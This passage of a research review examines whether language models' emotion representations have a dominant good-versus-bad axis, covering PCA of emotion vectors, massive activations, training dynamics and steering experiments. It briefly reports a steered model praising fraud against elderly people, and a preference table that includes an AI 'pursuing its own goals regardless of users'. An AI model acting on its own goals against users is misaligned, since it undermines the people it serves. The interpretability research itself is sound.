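4. They ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the leading principal components of the hidden states, taking as many as they needed to explain half the variance. They then removed these components from the emotion vectors.

The first component of the emotion vectors ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% of the variance and separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a human study, the first component correlated at 0.81 with ratings of pleasure and the second at 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

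Sofroniew and colleagues did not consider this "particularly surprising" and treated the result as a sanity check. They expected a simple embedding model to show similar structure if given the same stories, or even just the emotion words. The GloVe study supports that expectation. Its 27 emotion directions, derived from labelled Reddit comments, also fell into the expected order on valence, with joy, admiration and love at one end and anger and fear at the other.

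The 26% is a share of the variance among 171 averages. Averaging over 1,200 stories removes most of the differences between stories about the same emotion, such as their characters and plots. For example, if the choice of emotion explained a tenth of the variance between individual stories, the first component would explain only about 2.6% of that variance.

Removing the neutral components could also change the percentage, because the removed variance no longer counts towards the total. This step doesn't seem to have created the pattern, since Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings held without it.

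Human ratings of pleasure correlate with the first component at 0.81, so they account for about two-thirds (0.81² ≈ 0.66) of the variance along it. If the other 126 emotions behave like the 45 that the researchers could check, pleasure accounts, through this component, for roughly 0.66 × 26%, or 17%, of the variance among the emotion vectors.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports almost the same figures for a Gemma model, in which the first three components explain 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. It also points out that Anthropic's paper gives its own first two shares as 26% and 15% in one caption but 27% and 14% on the axes of several charts. The discrepancy is too small to matter. The Gemma model was a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant, so assistant training isn't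 necessary for valence to be the first component.

### The first component in different layers

Valence doesn't explain the most variance in every layer. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, researchers at ETH Zurich studied the same 171 emotions in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and the researchers ran both models on both sets of stories.

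Correlations with human valence ratings peaked between 0.72 and 0.83 in both models, but at different layers. In Apertus, which has 32 layers, the correlation on its own stories was 0.08 at layer 17, 0.62 at layer 20 and 0.72 at layer 23. In Gemma, which has 42 layers, the correlation on its own stories peaked much earlier, reaching 0.83 at layer 16, then fell to 0.14 at layer 17 and never rose above 0.21 again.

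Other measurements suggest that the model still represents valence after this sharp fall. The researchers compared how the emotions were arranged in each pair of layers, using a score where 1 means the arrangements are identical. In Gemma the score was never below 0.73, so the emotions kept much the same relationships to one another before and after the fall.

Valence may have dropped to a lower component. Suppose valence has a variance of 30 in one layer and some unrelated difference between the stories has a variance of 28, so valence is the first component. If the unrelated difference grows to 32 in the next layer, it becomes the first component, and the correlation between the first component and valence falls to zero even though the amount of valence information hasn't changed.

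The direction of the valence axis also changed between layers. When Apertus read its own stories, the valence directions from any two layers had an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.49. The researchers think the directions may have been mostly noise. Nine stories per emotion is a small sample compared with Anthropic's 1,200, so a less stable axis is unsurprising. The choice of stories had a larger effect on arousal. On Gemma's stories, arousal's correlation with the second component reached 0.45 in Apertus and over 0.4 in Gemma, but on Apertus's stories it was no more than 0.21 in either model.

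Valence was also easier to find than arousal in other studies. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), the first component of a set of emotion vectors correlated with valence at 0.89 in layer 4 and above 0.80 in most middle layers, while no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) also describes a first component that resembles valence, and the order of emotions is consistent across layers and models.

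These studies report the best of 30 or 40 layers, so their correlations are somewhat higher than those in a typical layer. Chance can't explain a correlation of 0.7 or more across 171 emotions, even after a search through every layer. But the studies show only that valence explains the most variance among emotions in some layers of each model, not that it does so in every layer.

### Why small sets of items give large shares

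Some studies report a first component that explains about twice the share of variance that Anthropic found. These studies also use far fewer items, which raises the share even when valence is no stronger.

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* used nine short stories that the researchers wrote, one for each emotional category, including anger, joy, tenderness and a neutral wait at the post office. A model paraphrased each story 50 times, and the researchers averaged the hidden states for each category. The first component of the nine averages, the nine-story axis, explained between 41% and 58% of the variance in 14 language models, with a median of 49%.

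*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) covers six emotions in models that process images as well as text. The first component explained 30% to 46% of the variance. Its median correlation with human valence ratings was 0.90, with a range from 0.47 to 0.98. That median is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only six emotions a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

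The highest share comes from *Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026), a small study in which the first component explained 59.5% of the variance among seven vectors. Usman gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, four coding tasks that were impossible to complete as stated. After its first attempt, the model received one of eight kinds of message, such as calm, encouragement, shame or a threat. For each kind, Usman averaged the hidden states at the end of the model's replies. He then subtracted the calm average from the other seven and scaled the resulting vectors to length 1.

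Subtracting the average from n vectors leaves at most n − 1 principal components. Nine vectors therefore have at most eight, which explain 12.5% of the variance each on average, and 171 vectors have up to 170, which explain 0.6% each. A first component that explains 49% of the variance is about four times the average with nine vectors, while one that explains 26% is 44 times the average with 171.

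A simple model makes the comparison fairer. Suppose that every emotion vector has two parts: a position on a common valence line, and a part of its own at right angles to everything else. Let r be the variance along the valence line divided by the squared length of the individual part. For n emotions, the first component's share is

(nr + 1) / (nr + n − 1).

Setting r to 0.34 gives 26% for 171 emotions, which matches the figure for Claude. With the same r, nine emotions would give (3.06 + 1)/(3.06 + 8), or 37%. The share is eleven points higher even though the geometry is the same and valence is no more important relative to everything else. The last column of the table lists this model's prediction for each study.

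| Study | Items | Average component | First component | Prediction with r = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 171 emotions | 0.6% | 26% | 26% |
| *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* | 171 emotions | 0.6% | 26.7% | 26% |
| *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* | 9 categories | 12.5% | 41–58% | 37% |
| Usman | 7 kinds of message | 16.7% | 59.5% | 40% |
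| *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* | 6 emotions | 20% | 30–46% | 43% |

Real emotions also overlap in ways other than valence, so the predictions are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the number of items explains much of the difference between the studies. The six-emotion figures are no higher than we would expect from Claude's 26%. The nine-category and seven-message figures are higher, and in both cases the choice of items could explain the remaining difference. A short list of basic emotions contains clear opposites, while a list of 171 includes many similar emotions that differ in ways other than valence.

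Explaining a large share of the variance also doesn't show that the first component is valence. The nine-story researchers scored descriptions of 28 emotional video clips along each model's axis and compared the scores with viewers' ratings of the clips. The correlation was 0.93 or higher for all six Qwen3 models, but only 0.28 for Pythia-1.4B, 0.13 for TinyLlama and 0.03 for BLOOM-560M. In these three older models, the first component barely tracked valence but still explained at least 41% of the variance.

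The same method produced usable directions for 20 other concepts, including urgency and complexity, when the researchers wrote nine stories for each. For 17 of these concepts, a random story from one end scored above a random story from the other end at least 95% of the time. The first component tends to follow whatever the stories vary in, so it reflects valence in stories about emotions partly because someone chose those stories to differ emotionally.

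The researchers also recorded EEG (electrical activity at the scalp) from 123 people as they watched the 28 clips. A linear model predicted each clip's position on the Qwen3-4B valence axis from the average EEG recording, with a correlation of 0.80. But much of this came from a few strongly emotional clips. At the electrode with the strongest signal, the correlation was 0.87 for the nine clips showing anger, amusement or tenderness and −0.02 for the other 19. Brain activity and the model's axis both separate anger from warm, pleasant feelings, but there is little sign that they match on finer differences.

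Usman compared the first component with a hand-labelled contrast between negative messages (pressure, threat and shame) and positive ones (curiosity and encouragement), and found a cosine similarity of 0.951. But the messages differed in more than tone. The pressure message told the model that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, while the encouraging one described honesty as "the right move", so the component could just as easily separate honesty from cheating as pleasant from unpleasant. The labelled contrast also used five of the seven vectors that produced the component, which makes close agreement more likely. Usman calls the analysis exploratory and notes that he assigned the labels afterwards.

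### What comes first in raw hidden states

All of these studies use items that differ in emotion or word meaning, and most average the hidden states and subtract what the items share. Without these steps, good versus bad usually isn't the largest component, and the largest one may have little to do with meaning.

In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on 399 words that people had rated for pleasantness. They put each word into the sentence "This is WORD" and scored it by how much closer its vector was to those of 25 pleasant words than to those of 25 unpleasant ones. In the top layer, these scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.32. Just 8 of the 768 numbers in each vector made up more than 80% of its length and obscured the rest.

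When the researchers subtracted the average vector and removed the first eight principal components, the correlation rose to 0.76. This shows that good versus bad was not the largest component, since removing that component would have destroyed it. Smaller components carried valence, and the larger ones had obscured it. The removed components helped predict the part of speech of the next word. They were large because they reflected grammar and prediction rather than the word's meaning.

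Researchers now call these outsized numbers massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as a handful of coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual, concentrated at one token position and largely unchanged from one text to another. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on inputs from several tasks and found that, after the massive activation appeared, the hidden state containing it pointed in nearly the same direction for every input. That hidden state can therefore carry very little information about the text.

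Massive activations seem to help with attention, the step in which each token gathers information from earlier tokens. A token's attention weights must add up to 1, even when the earlier tokens contain nothing relevant. A token with a massive activation can serve as an "attention sink" that harmlessly absorbs the unneeded weight. Removing massive activations can therefore make the model's output worse.

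Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much variance massive activations create. They ran Wikipedia text through ten models and applied principal component analysis to the hidden states of individual tokens in a middle layer. The first component explained 99.9% of the variance in Qwen 2.5 7B, 97% in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, 78% in Gemma 2 2B and 70% in Gemma 2 9B.

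A single unusual token can account for most of the variance because variance depends on squared distance from the mean. Suppose that one token in 100 has a massive activation 60 times as large as the standard deviation of the other tokens, which is 1. The massive activation adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 60², or about 36, to the variance, which is 97% of the total of 37.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the massive activation is mainly at the first token. When Delisle and Tan left that token out, the first component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, leaving it out barely changed the share, which was still 99.7%. The share also varied by layer in Pythia-1.4B, where it was 93% to 94% at the two earlier layers they tested but only 11% at the last.

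This explains why studies can get very different results for the same kind of model. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), models with massive activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, needed only one or two components to explain 50% to 90% of the variance in their middle layers. Llama-3-8B needed hundreds, and its largest activations were only about 30 to 40, compared with around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A difference in whether the researchers counted the first token would explain the apparent conflict with the 97% for Llama 3.1 8B.

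*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) also gives lower figures. On a sample of instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the largest single coordinate explained about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five explained about 19%. A coordinate is one of the numbers in the vector, whereas a principal component can combine many of them, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Delisle and Tan's. They do show that a few unusually large coordinates don't always account for most of the variance.

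Averaging over tokens doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the first token has an activation of 8,000, it adds 80 to the average of a 100-token story but only 40 to the average of a 200-token story. Differences in story length could then produce a large component. Starting at the 50th token, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, avoids this when the massive activation is at the beginning. Their step of removing neutral components could also help, but its effect will vary between models. This step removes enough components to explain half the variance, so in a model where one component explains 97%, it removes only that one.

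Delisle and Tan show how misleading a high share of explained variance can be. They tested sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into separate features and then try to rebuild the original vectors from them. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rebuilt vectors explained 99.96% of the variance, but almost all of that variance lay along the first component. The autoencoder missed 33% of the variance outside that component, where the information about the text would mostly be.

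### What "dominates" can mean

When researchers compare a broad set of words or emotions and subtract what the items have in common, the largest component usually separates good from bad. For emotions, this component explains about a quarter of the variance among 171 averages and a larger share in smaller sets. For words, Kozlowski and colleagues found it in scores on 28 chosen scales, which they calculated from the embedding matrix rather than from hidden states.

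In Claude, the first component of the emotion vectors explains more variance than any other, but 74% of the variance lies outside it. The remaining variance includes arousal and whatever distinguishes anger from fear. Anger and fear are both negative, so a model that stored emotions only as good or bad could not tell them apart.

The results also don't show that good versus bad explains a large share of the total variance in a model's hidden states. Suppose that valence explained 26% of the variance outside the first component in Qwen 2.5 7B's raw hidden states. Only about 0.1% of the total variance lies outside that component, so valence would explain about 0.026% of the total. The share would probably be even smaller for Wikipedia articles, which are unlikely to vary in emotion as much as the stories do. When Lu and colleagues analysed characters instead of emotions, the first component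 reflected how closely a character resembled the default assistant, which suggests that valence is the first component only for some kinds of item.

Variance is also a poor measure of how much the model uses a direction. A massive activation can be important to the model while carrying almost no meaning, and a component with little variance could still determine which word comes next.

These emotion studies compared their components with human ratings of pleasure or valence, so they can't show whether the components also represent moral goodness. In both Claude and the base Gemma model, the negative end of the first component is fear, which is unpleasant but not wrong. Guilt would be a better test because it feels bad, yet people often think that someone who has done harm ought to feel it. Gloating would also be useful, since it feels good but most people disapprove of it. Researchers could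 ask volunteers to rate how pleasant and how admirable each of the 171 emotions is, then check which ratings the first component follows when the two disagree.

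## Why learning from text produces a strong evaluative direction

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token in ordinary text, which has no labels for good and bad. The evaluative direction must therefore come from patterns in the text, from the way networks learn, or from later training on people's preferences.

### Tone helps to predict later words

The tone of a passage usually lasts for many words. A product review that opens with "terrible" is more likely to include "broken" and "refund" later, so a model that tracks tone can predict such words a little better. If knowing the tone reduces the model's uncertainty by an average of 0.02 bits per word, the total reduction over a 200-word review is 4 bits. Making one correct word 16 times more probable would give the same reduction.

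Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had 4,096 units, each holding one number, and one of them tracked sentiment. Using only this unit, they sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096. When they held the unit at a high or low value while the network wrote, the reviews came out favourable or unfavourable.

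This shows that prediction can produce a sentiment feature without any labels. But people write reviews to say whether something is good, so tone predicts much more of a review than of an encyclopedia article. Radford and colleagues chose the reviews for this reason. We can't tell from their network how prominent sentiment would be in a model trained on general text.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, which learned from general text. It used adjectives in sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible." Five methods, two of which used no labels, gave similar directions in GPT-2's first layer, with cosines between 0.73 and 0.99. This agreement isn't surprising, because the adjectives differed mainly in sentiment.

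The more useful finding concerns where the models store sentiment. In one experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model read that one person loves parties and another hates them, then had to complete a sentence about how one of them feels about an invitation. Tigges and colleagues measured the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous". They then replaced the information that later tokens read from certain positions with information from a version where the preferences were reversed:

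- Replacing it at the whole phrase about each person's preference, including the comma, reduced the gap by 75%.
- Replacing it only at the words before the comma reduced the gap by 38%.
- Replacing it only at the comma reduced the gap by 37%.

A comma has no tone of its own, so the model must have gathered the phrase's tone there. The model relied on punctuation more when the phrase was further away. Changing the full stops after the phrases had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases themselves when there was no extra text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 tokens of irrelevant text in between.

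The same thing happened with real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token cut accuracy to 62% (chance is 50%). Removing it only at commas cut accuracy to 82%, so the commas accounted for nearly half of the drop. Removing random directions instead made almost no difference.

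Hidden states also carry information about the tone of upcoming text. In *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, Gagne and Dayan (2023) predicted the sentiment of a finished sentence from a model's hidden states partway through it. Their predictions were well calibrated, and the word "but" could change them dramatically.

Sofroniew and colleagues found similar effects in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote two prompts from someone married for ten years. One says things have been "really hard" lately and the other says "really good", but both then describe the same anniversary party in identical words. In early layers, the score along the "happy" direction differed mainly at "hard" and "good". In late layers, the scores also differed across the party description, and the difference was large just before the reply. In a separate test, emotion scores just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with those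 in the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message.

The emotion directions mostly reflected the current or upcoming phrase, though, so the model doesn't seem to represent one constant mood. When a text returned to someone mentioned earlier, that person's emotion reappeared in the later layers, which suggests that the model retrieves emotions when they become relevant. This still fits the prediction explanation, because the model only has to represent tone where it helps to predict what comes next.

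Persistence explains why a model would represent tone, but not why tone would be the largest component. The topic, language and style of a passage also persist and help predict later words.

### Different kinds of good share the same neighbouring words

Cho and colleagues point out that English uses the same word for a good deed, a good meal and a good sentence, and von Wright noted that other languages do much the same. "Wonderful", "terrible" and "awful" also apply to a similarly wide range of things. A system that learns what words mean from the words around them will therefore represent very different good things as similar in some way.

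Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out how this happens in a simplified version of word2vec, a system that learns one vector per word. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and let PᵢPⱼ be what that probability would be if words occurred independently. In the simplest case, training tries to make the product of the two words' vectors equal to

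Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

M is 1 for a pair of words that occur together three times as often as chance, 0 if they occur together as often as chance, and −1 if a third as often. The vectors have too few dimensions to match every value of M, so training keeps the strongest patterns.

Two words can get similar vectors if they occur near similar words, even if they rarely occur together. "Rescue" and "soup" seldom appear in the same sentence, but both can occur near "good" and "wonderful". "Fraud" and "mould" are more likely to occur near "bad" and "disgusting".

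*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) describes a related effect in word-vector arithmetic, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The pattern survives even after researchers remove every co-occurrence of the pairs involved, such as "king" with "queen", from the training data, because other words supply enough information to recover it. By the same reasoning, a model could learn a good–bad direction without sentences that compare rescues with soups.

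The GloVe results support the vocabulary explanation, because GloVe learns only from neighbouring words and its valence direction already combines beauty with morality.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* derived valence and arousal axes in Llama 3.1 8B from emotional Reddit comments, then used them to score 44,728 individual words. At the best layers, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. The researchers' explanation is that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't supply. Individual words carry much more information about valence, which helps explain why it is usually a stronger dimension than arousal.

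Context can reverse a word's tone, so neighbouring words can't be the whole explanation. In "Don't doubt it", "doubt" is reassuring. Tigges and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 27 examples of negation and compared the negated word's sentiment score in the first and tenth layers. The score changed sign in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on which method they used to find the sentiment direction. The model seems to start with the word's usual tone and revise it based on the context.

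The effect of shared vocabulary is also hard to separate from the way the world works. Kind deeds attract praise, and rotten food is both unpleasant and harmful, so different kinds of good would often occur together even if each had its own word. Researchers could test the effect of vocabulary by replacing "good" and similar words in the training text with a different made-up word for each kind of good. If shared vocabulary is a major cause, the good–bad component should shrink.

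### Positive words and the similarity of good things

People use positive words more often than negative ones. This imbalance reduces the variance that the contrast between them accounts for, so it doesn't explain why the contrast is large. Suppose all good words sit at one point and all bad words at another, a distance D away. If a share p of the words is good, the variance along the line between the points is p(1 − p)D². This is 0.25D² when half the words are good, but only 0.16D² when 80% are. The imbalance also moves the average towards the positive end, so a neutral word can look slightly negative once researchers subtract the average.

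Good things also tend to resemble one another more than bad things do, as the psychologists Alves, Koch and Unkelbach argue in *Why Good Is More Alike Than Bad* (2017). Part of their explanation is that on many scales the good range lies in the middle, with a bad range on either side. For example, a bath can be too hot or too cold, but comfortable baths are all about the same temperature.

This helps explain why a model would have a separate evaluative direction. A temperature direction can't separate comfortable baths from uncomfortable ones, because baths can be uncomfortable by being too hot or too cold. But the need for a separate direction doesn't explain why that direction would account for the most variance. If bad things differ from one another in many ways, those differences add variance to other components and reduce the share that good versus bad explains.

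### Networks learn strong patterns first

The way networks learn could also favour good versus bad. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) analysed a simple network that predicts an item's properties from its name. In one example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Only the canary and the salmon can move, and each item also has a property of its own, such as flying or having petals.

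The network is linear, which means that it only multiplies and adds. It multiplies the input by one table of weights and the result by a second table, and both tables start with values close to zero. Saxe and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split the relationship between items and properties into separate patterns. One pattern separates animals from plants. Weaker ones separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower. Each pattern has a singular value s, which measures its strength, and the time the network takes to learn the pattern is about

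t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

ε is the pattern's tiny starting strength in the network, and τ sets the unit of time. If τ is 1 and ε is 0.001, a pattern with a strength of 1 takes ln(1,000) = 6.9 units of time. A pattern with a strength of 4 takes ln(4,000)/4 = 2.1 units, so the network learns it 3.3 times sooner. This ratio gets closer to 4 as the starting strength gets smaller.

The ordering depends on having two tables of weights. A network with only one takes τ ln(s/ε) to learn a pattern, which gives 6.9 and 8.3 units for the same two patterns, so it learns strong and weak patterns at roughly the same time.

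Karkada and colleagues found almost the same equation for their word2vec-like models:

t = (1/λ) ln(λ/v₀),

where λ is the strength of a pattern in the table of M values and v₀ is the starting variance of the word vectors along it. As training continues, this variance rises from v₀ to λ. The patterns that the model learns first therefore also end up with the most variance, so they become the leading principal components. Karkada and colleagues had to simplify word2vec to solve the mathematics, but their models closely matched the real system when they trained both on Wikipedia.

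Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extended the idea to models that predict the next word. They also found that learning time is inversely proportional to a pattern's strength, although their proof uses squared error instead of the usual measure of prediction error. In an experiment with the usual measure, they trained a small two-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on sentences about animals and plants. The model could tell the two groups apart after 20 passes through the data. It learned narrower distinctions, such as which animals live in water, between 40 and 200 passes.

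### When good versus bad is the strongest pattern

These theories explain why strong, broad contrasts come first, but researchers have to establish from data whether good versus bad is one of them.

A weak contrast can be strong overall if it applies to enough words. Suppose there are 100 words in ten topics, with five good words and five bad ones in each topic. For a pair of words, sharing a topic adds 0.4 to M, having the same tone adds 0.05, and having opposite tones subtracts 0.05. Topic has eight times as much effect as tone on any one pair. But each topic pattern covers only ten words, so its strength is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The tone pattern covers all 100 words, so its strength is 0.05 × 100 = 5, making it the strongest pattern.

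If only 40 of the words have any tone, with two good and two bad in each topic, the strength of the tone pattern falls to 0.05 × 40 = 2, and every topic pattern is now stronger.

Saxe and colleagues derived a similar trade-off for categories. How well a network learns a category depends on the product of the number of members, the number of properties, and how reliably the members share those properties. Having many members and many shared properties can therefore make up for weak links between them.

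Good versus bad doesn't seem to be the strongest pattern in general text. When Karkada and colleagues trained models on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the leading patterns corresponded to topics. Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed simplified collections of children's stories and Wikipedia text and found that the leading patterns often had no clear meaning on their own. Combinations of them mostly picked out grammatical groups, such as past-tense verbs and proper names. Their samples used short contexts and only 1,000 different words, which favours grammar over meaning. Still, both studies agree with the results from raw hidden states, where the largest components also have little to do with good and bad.

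Averaging can remove this competition. For each emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over stories on the same 100 topics. This is like removing the topic patterns from the example with 100 words, which leaves tone as the strongest pattern.

The theories also predict that the leading component's share of the variance should rise early in training and then fall somewhat. In the example with patterns of strengths 4 and 1, the network at first represents neither pattern much more strongly than the other. Once it has learned only the stronger pattern, that pattern explains nearly all the variance. When it has learned both, the stronger pattern's share falls to 4/5, or 80%.

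*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025), a study of steering that includes emotions, tracked the first five components over six stages of training. They explained similar shares of the variance at first, and then the first component's share grew. This matches the predicted rise but not the predicted fall after it. Six stages may be too few to show the fall, or a large model may not follow the simple theory. The first component may also not be valence, so this is only weak evidence about good and bad.

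### What preference training changes

After learning to predict text, most commercial models go through post-training, which turns them into assistants, partly by rewarding answers that people or other graders prefer. This preference training isn't needed to produce a good–bad direction, since the base Gemma model, GPT-2 and Pythia all have one without it.

Preference training could still change the direction or how strongly a model uses it. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training on neutral prompts and on emotionally difficult ones, such as a question about how Claude feels about being withdrawn from service. They measured the emotion directions just before the reply. The scores from the two versions correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones, so post-training preserved much of the pattern.

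It also consistently raised scores for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy", and lowered them for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The shifts on neutral and difficult prompts correlated at 0.90, so they didn't depend much on the subject. They were larger in later layers, which are closer to the model's output.

Overall, post-training moved the model's replies towards lower valence and lower arousal. When a user called the model "basically perfect", the base version replied that it was flattered, while the post-trained version replied that such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the model away from both flattery and hostility. A less cheerful reply can therefore be the one that earns approval, which is a reason to treat approval and positive tone as separate.

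The model ranked most of the 64 activities similarly before and after post-training, but afterward it consistently gave lower ratings to unsafe and misaligned ones. Post-training combines several methods, so we can't attribute either this change or the change in emotional tone to preference training alone.

The comparison used the same emotion directions for both versions and assumed that the directions kept their meaning. It can show that the model's scores moved along these directions, but not whether the directions changed or whether valence came to explain more of the variance. To find out, researchers would need to derive the emotion vectors separately for each version and compare the components.

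Some later training changes where valence is easiest to find. *Nine Emotion Centroids* reports that the valence axis shifts to the last layer in "reasoning-distilled" models, which learn by imitating another model's step-by-step reasoning. Researchers who compare models at only one layer could therefore mistake a change in location for a change in strength.

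## What changes when the evaluative direction is strengthened or removed

A direction can account for a lot of variance without much affecting the model's output. Suppose a model scores an answer by multiplying each number in the hidden state by a weight and adding the results. Moving the hidden state one unit along a direction d changes the score by w·d, where w is the list of weights. If the hidden states have a variance of 100 along d but w·d is 0, moving along d doesn't change the score. A direction with a variance of 1 and a w·d of 2 adds 2² × 1 = 4 to the variance of the score.

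Researchers can roughly measure w·d by steering, which means moving the hidden state a chosen distance and seeing how the output changes. The measure is rough because the later layers of a real model do more than multiply and add, so the effect can depend on the text and the size of the step. Steering also adds everything the direction contains, so if a "pleasant" direction is partly a "morally right" direction, the experiment changes both.

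### Moving a word along one scale

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether changing how a model represents one quality of a word also changes how it rates the word's other qualities. They asked Gemma 3 models whether a word such as "winter" was more associated with "kind" or "cruel", and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They measured each quality with ten pairs of opposites, presenting each pair in both orders. Then they moved the stored vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of its length, rescaled it to its original length, and asked about kindness again.

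Making "winter" more beautiful also made it kinder. Across all pairs of the 28 scales, this side effect grew in proportion to the cosine between the two scales. For the most closely aligned pairs, it averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest model, with one billion parameters. It was weaker in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models but followed the same pattern.

Geometry alone predicts much of this. Suppose a word's vector has length 1 and is at right angles to two scales, and the cosine between the scales is 0.3. Shifting the vector by 0.35 along the first scale and rescaling it to length 1 puts it at 0.35/√(1 + 0.35²) = 0.33 on the first scale and 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.10 on the second. A model that uses the second scale to rate kindness will then rate the word slightly kinder. The experiment adds evidence that the models use these directions when they answer.

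The side effect may not be a mistake, because the question was about associations and people also tend to rate beautiful things as kind. The cosines between the scales correlated at 0.76 with the corresponding correlations in the human survey. Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening, which rescales the space so that word vectors vary equally in every direction. This reduces overlap between scales, but it also cut the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. So the overlap carries information about how people use words. It becomes a problem when a model has to judge whether a beautiful gesture was kind, and we can't tell from a test on single words whether context corrects for it.

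### Steering preferences

The preference experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues used 64 activities, ranging from helpful and sociable to tedious and dangerous. The researchers had Claude choose between activities. They also asked it how it would feel about each one, and measured its activations along the emotion directions at the words naming the activity. Scores along the "blissful" direction correlated with the activities' Elo ratings at 0.71, and scores along the "hostile" direction at −0.74.

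Researchers steered the model on half the activities and left the other half alone. Steering with "blissful" raised the activities' ratings by 212 points, which on the usual chess scale would turn an even contest into a 77% chance of winning. Steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303 points, which would turn an even contest into a 15% chance. Across 35 emotion directions, those that correlated most strongly with preference also had the largest steering effects (r = 0.85).

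The correlations were about the same in every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Information about the model's preferences was therefore present in many layers where steering had little effect.

Does this mean that pleasantness drives the model's choices? Pleasantness certainly seems to matter. When Claude rated the valence of each emotion word, these ratings correlated at 0.76 with how closely the emotion's direction tracked preference. But a correlation of 0.71 between bliss and preference leaves half the variance in the ratings unexplained (0.71² = 0.50), and the exceptions are informative:

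| Activity | Elo rating | "Blissful" score |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting uncertainty or possible error | 2885 | 0.004 |
| Fact-checking and correcting misinformation | 2162 | 0.000 |
| Brainstorming wild ideas | 2023 | 0.038 |
| Doing genuinely boring work | 1159 | 0.023 |
| Pursuing its own goals regardless of users | 744 | 0.009 |

Admitting uncertainty was rated highest of all 64 activities but scored close to zero for bliss. Pursuing the model's own goals was rated far lower, though it scored higher for bliss. Developers want assistants to be honest and to do what users ask, so these ratings seem to reflect approval more than pleasantness.

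Some activities may also have risen in the preference ratings because the steered model was no longer responding to what they were. The preference experiment used a steering strength of 0.5, relative to the typical length of a hidden state. In a separate test, Sofroniew and colleagues added the "blissful" direction while asking the model to describe defrauding elderly people. At a strength of 0.3, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity", but at 0.5 it wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud.

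"Blissful" and "hostile" also differ in more than pleasantness, since hostility is a way of treating people badly. The results are equally consistent with a model that seeks pleasant things and with a general good–bad signal that represents pleasantness and approval together. Steering with "smug" and "remorseful", both on the list of 171 emotions, would be a better test, because smugness feels good but few people admire it, and remorse feels bad but people often approve of it.

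### Choosing between places with identical descriptions

Steering often changes what a model writes, and the model may then simply respond to its own cheerful or gloomy words. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found a way to hold the words fixed. Their method relies on the key-value cache, the store of vectors that a model saves for each token so that later tokens can retrieve information from it. The main version of the experiment had four steps:

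1. They built a valence direction from passages about contentment, absorption in work, relief and serenity, minus passages about distress, frustration, weariness and dread. They removed the ten leading components of neutral passages from it.
2. Without any steering, the model wrote six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2.
3. The model processed the whole conversation again while the researchers added the valence direction, but only during the turns about one of the zones.
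4. They switched the steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in.

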